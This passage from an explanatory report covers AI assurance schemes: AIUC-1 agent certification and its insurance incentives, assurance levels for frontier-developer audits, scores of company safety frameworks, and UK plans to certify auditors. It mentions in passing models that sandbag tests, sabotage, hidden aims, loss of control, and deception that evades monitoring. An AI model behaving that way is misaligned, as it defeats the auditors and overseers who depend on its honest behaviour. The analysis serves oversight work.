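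AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast interview with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, argues that insurance through Lloyd's of London gives the tester "skin in the game". This incentive distinguishes AIUC from credit rating agencies, but its strength depends on who pays the claims.

Suppose a weak agent would bring AIUC $50,000 a year in fees and premiums and lead to an average of $80,000 a year in insured claims. If AIUC paid all the claims, it would lose $30,000 a year by certifying the agent. If other insurers paid three quarters of the claims, AIUC would pay only $20,000 and make $30,000. Those insurers would then have the strongest reason to want strict tests, but they would have to check AIUC's work to make sure the tests were strict.

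Insurance also gives AIUC no reason to prevent harm that never leads to a claim. A pensioner who cannot trace the fraud to Calder's chatbot will not sue Calder, so Calder will not claim on its policy.

Other organizations have an interest in the scheme's success. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, sells the audits, and so does BSI, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. KPMG announced it would join the consortium that helps shape the standard its own agent has to meet. The AICPA runs the peer reviews of SOC 2 auditors. If the October offering is a joint venture, as EisnerAmper calls it, the AICPA also has a stake in something those auditors will sell.

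None of this is evidence that AIUC has passed a bad agent. AIUC could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many agents fail, how many fail a later retest, and how much it pays out in claims.

### Assurance levels for frontier developers

AIUC-1 applies to one agent at a time. A group led by Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants auditors to examine entire companies that develop the most capable models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use confidential information to check a developer's claims, then judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice.

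The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Misuse here includes fraud and sexual images made without consent, so the proposal covers victims whom most security certificates do not. It leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

An audit can describe one system accurately and still mislead people about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". An auditor might examine a company's best-behaved product and never see a riskier internal model. The break-ins of summer 2026 fit this description because they happened during tests rather than in the products customers use. The auditor might also test a chatbot shortly before the company relaxes one of its filters, or examine a well-protected product while the model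 weights are stored on a poorly protected server.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. Each level includes the access from the levels below it.

| Level | Access | Main methods | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, the model's written reasoning, a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous abilities, limited attack testing, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, hidden systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
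| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, safety documents, samples of training logs, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, checking that customers get the model that was audited | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and internal communications about safety | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
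| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records of the entire infrastructure, inspections at short notice | Several independent teams, physical tests of hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks, and the auditor accepts most of what the company says. It would support a conclusion such as "we found no evidence that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack", but not "this company is safe". At AAL-2, the auditor spends months gathering direct evidence and can catch a company that published only its favourable test results. AAL-4 is meant to work even if the company is trying to cheat, and might support an agreement between the United States and China.

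The higher levels include several remedies that earlier evidence supports. AAL-2 includes repeating a sample of the company's tests, which resembles the rechecks in Gujarat. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must pay the auditor, and an oversight body can inspect the audit. Findings lapse when the company changes something they depend on, rather than after a fixed term.

AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached when the proposal appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on how to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with large investments, and they called both dates uncertain. They recommended that all frontier AI meet AAL-1 and that the leading developers reach AAL-2 soon.

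Audit costs are modest for a large developer. The federal discussion draft would cover only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and two $1 million audits a year would cost the smallest of them about 0.4% of its revenue. A start-up like the one that paid Delve $6,000 would have to pay 50 times as much for even the cheapest AAL-1 audit.

Nobody has shown that an AAL-2 audit catches what it is supposed to catch. Researchers could test this by planting faults, for example by having a cooperating company hide unfavourable test results from its auditor. The cost estimates are also very uncertain, as the proposal acknowledges. Its many co-authors include employees of AIUC, METR and UL Solutions, and some of these organisations would gain work if the proposal were adopted.

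A more basic limitation is that the levels mostly measure how well an audit guards against errors and deception by the company. An honest developer can still be wrong about its model. AAL-2 auditors would look for models that deliberately perform badly in tests, and AAL-3 auditors would study models' internals in depth, but Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at AAL-3. Even an auditor with complete access has to infer from tests how a model will behave in real use.

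### Outside reviews so far

A few outsiders have already reviewed developers' risk assessments. Brundage and colleagues consider METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its AI to be among the first AAL-1 audits. Outsiders also reviewed the safety work for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published. Such a review is especially useful before release, because a developer cannot withdraw published weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems. The examiners were experts, but they had a commercial interest in the result.

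Such reviews were unusual at the end of 2025, when most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer. Developers could strongly influence when a deeper assessment took place, what it covered and what the public learned of it. Developers' reports on new models sometimes didn't name the evaluators, so readers could not ask them what they had seen.

Deeper access could settle disputes about facts inside a company, such as the one over RAND's rating of Anthropic's security. But people may still argue about why a model did something, as Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute did over records of the same test.

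METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's models after the Hugging Face break-in, so they had a known failure to explain. A reviewer of a risk report instead has to judge an argument that nothing serious will go wrong, and may not learn for years whether it was sound.

### Scores for developers' safety frameworks

An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules only if the rules are clear enough to tell when the company has broken them. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to identify and control catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work, or worked at the time, for SaferAI, which had already rated developers' frameworks.

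The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted each criterion. They scored every company on every criterion, producing 780 scores in all. For each score, they published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so that readers can challenge individual judgements.

Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the total for an imaginary company that matched the best score any developer achieved on each criterion.

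| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could score three times the median by copying commitments its competitors have already made. This peer ceiling is the most useful result because it counters the objection that the criteria are too demanding for a young industry. Governance has the largest gap, probably because companies can borrow practices from other industries. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

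The results on safeguards are less encouraging. The area called "treating risks" covers protection against theft and misuse, evidence that a system is safe, and continuing checks on whether safeguards still work. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them. For loss of control, where an AI system escapes human oversight, they mostly described open research questions. An outsider reading such a framework cannot tell in advance what evidence would persuade the company that its safeguards are good enough.

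Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions, a gap researchers also found in NIST's framework. Phrases such as "may consider" left companies free to decide whether to pause development. Some companies also weakened their frameworks in later versions without a clear justification.

These scores measure what companies promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promised. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it has dealt with a third of its risks. They also acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement.

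Vague promises matter more now that laws refer to the frameworks that contain them. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to pause development at a measurable threshold can clearly break that promise, while one that says it "may consider" a pause hardly can. If regulators and auditors check only whether companies follow their own frameworks, the companies that make the most precise promises take the greatest legal risk.

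ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar weakness because companies choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. The peer ceiling could give the verifiers in the federal draft a starting point for judging whether a framework is adequate. A company could not easily call a commitment impractical if a competitor already makes it.

### Certifying people, processes or firms

Wider assessments need more auditors who understand AI, and buyers need a way to identify the good ones. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) compares three approaches. It excludes the certification of AI products, so all three concern the people who check AI.

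| Approach | What somebody checks | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register professionals | An auditor's skills and knowledge | Firms can show that their staff are qualified | Needs training and qualifications that barely exist |
| Certify processes | A method, such as an audit for bias | Customers get more consistent services | Slow and costly, and may fix a method too early |
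| Accredit firms | Whether a firm is competent, impartial and consistent | Customers can look up a firm's accreditation | Few suitable standards, and firms do very different work |

The department chose certifying professionals as the best option in the near term. It argued that experts still disagree on how to assess AI, so certifying a process could suggest a consensus that does not exist. Auditors also combine methods differently for each client. The department saw a warning in Common Criteria, whose slow approvals and high cost deterred many firms.

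The roadmap rejected accreditation for the time being because the market was too young and varied. That reason is now weaker for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. UKAS was still running a pilot for certifiers of that standard when the roadmap appeared, but it has continued to develop the accreditation, and BSI has since received it.

The department thought it would be premature to set up a regulator for the profession at once. According to BCS, the British professional body for computing, it instead planned a consortium that would write a code of ethics and a skills framework in its first year. BCS had called for a register of AI assurance professionals and says its recommendations appear throughout the roadmap, so the approach suited at least one organisation that might run such a scheme. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) had set out options for creating a profession two months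 before the roadmap.

The department had evidence of a skills shortage, with British firms reporting that they struggled to hire people who understood machine learning, law and governance together. Individuals could get certificates in AI assurance, but the issuing bodies lacked UKAS accreditation and the quality of the certificates was hard to judge. The department also cited a finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. A better-trained auditor might recognise such a tool.

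But training does not remove auditors' reasons to be lenient. Gujarat's pollution auditors were qualified and licensed when they misreported their readings. Britain's plan would help honest auditors do better work, but it would do less to stop skilled auditors from being lenient to keep a client.

Registration could still contribute to accountability. If a named person signs each audit and can lose the right to practise, that person has something to lose even if the firm closes and reopens under another name. For this to work, the professional body would have to investigate complaints and remove people from the register.

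Qualified auditors also need information from the companies they audit. The roadmap reports that companies often withhold it because of commercial secrecy, and sometimes because they don't know what an auditor needs. One possible solution is a secure computing environment in which auditors can test a model without copying it. As of January 2026, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried this only on small systems that customers do not use.

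### From certification towards supervision

These schemes close most of the gap where security certification was too narrow in scope and a test already existed. They provide evidence that a security certificate mostly lacks. AIUC-1 can show whether an agent obeyed hidden instructions or acted without permission. An AAL-1 audit can show that a model's safeguards are easy to get around, and an AAL-2 audit can show that a company ignored its own rule for releasing a model.

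These assessments close less of the gap for ordinary misuse. AIUC-1's published summaries do not mention any test in which a tester poses as a fraudster. The proposal for frontier audits includes fraud, but the typical AAL-1 tests focus on dangerous abilities such as hacking and biology. None of the schemes gives a victim the right to an answer from the company.

Assessment methods fall furthest short in detecting a model's hidden aims. Deeper access to the model's internals gives researchers more to examine, but they still lack a method for finding those aims.

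There is also little evidence on whether these assessments work. AIUC-1 dates only from 2025, and the upper assurance levels have not been put into practice. Claims on AIUC's insurance could eventually show whether certified agents cause fewer losses, although the figures for Cyber Essentials show how easily selection can distort such a comparison.

AIUC-1 is still a certification, but because it is linked to insurance, an insurer may lose money if an agent did not deserve its certificate. Assessments at the lower assurance levels are closer to an investigator's report. They give findings with reasons and stated assumptions, which readers have to evaluate.

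An AAL-3 auditor, who would stay for years, could examine any decision, and would take no money from the company, would resemble a bank supervisor more than a certifier. The auditor could do much of what Bovens expects of a forum, by asking questions that the company did not choose and judging the answers, but could not fine the company or order it to withdraw a model. Brundage and colleagues would leave enforcement to governments and propose a separate body to discipline bad auditors.

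Under their proposal, the full audit report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might see only a summary or redacted version. A woman depicted in a deepfake could learn from the summary that auditors had examined the image generator that made it. To find out what the company knew about the generator, she would still need a regulator or court that could obtain the full report.
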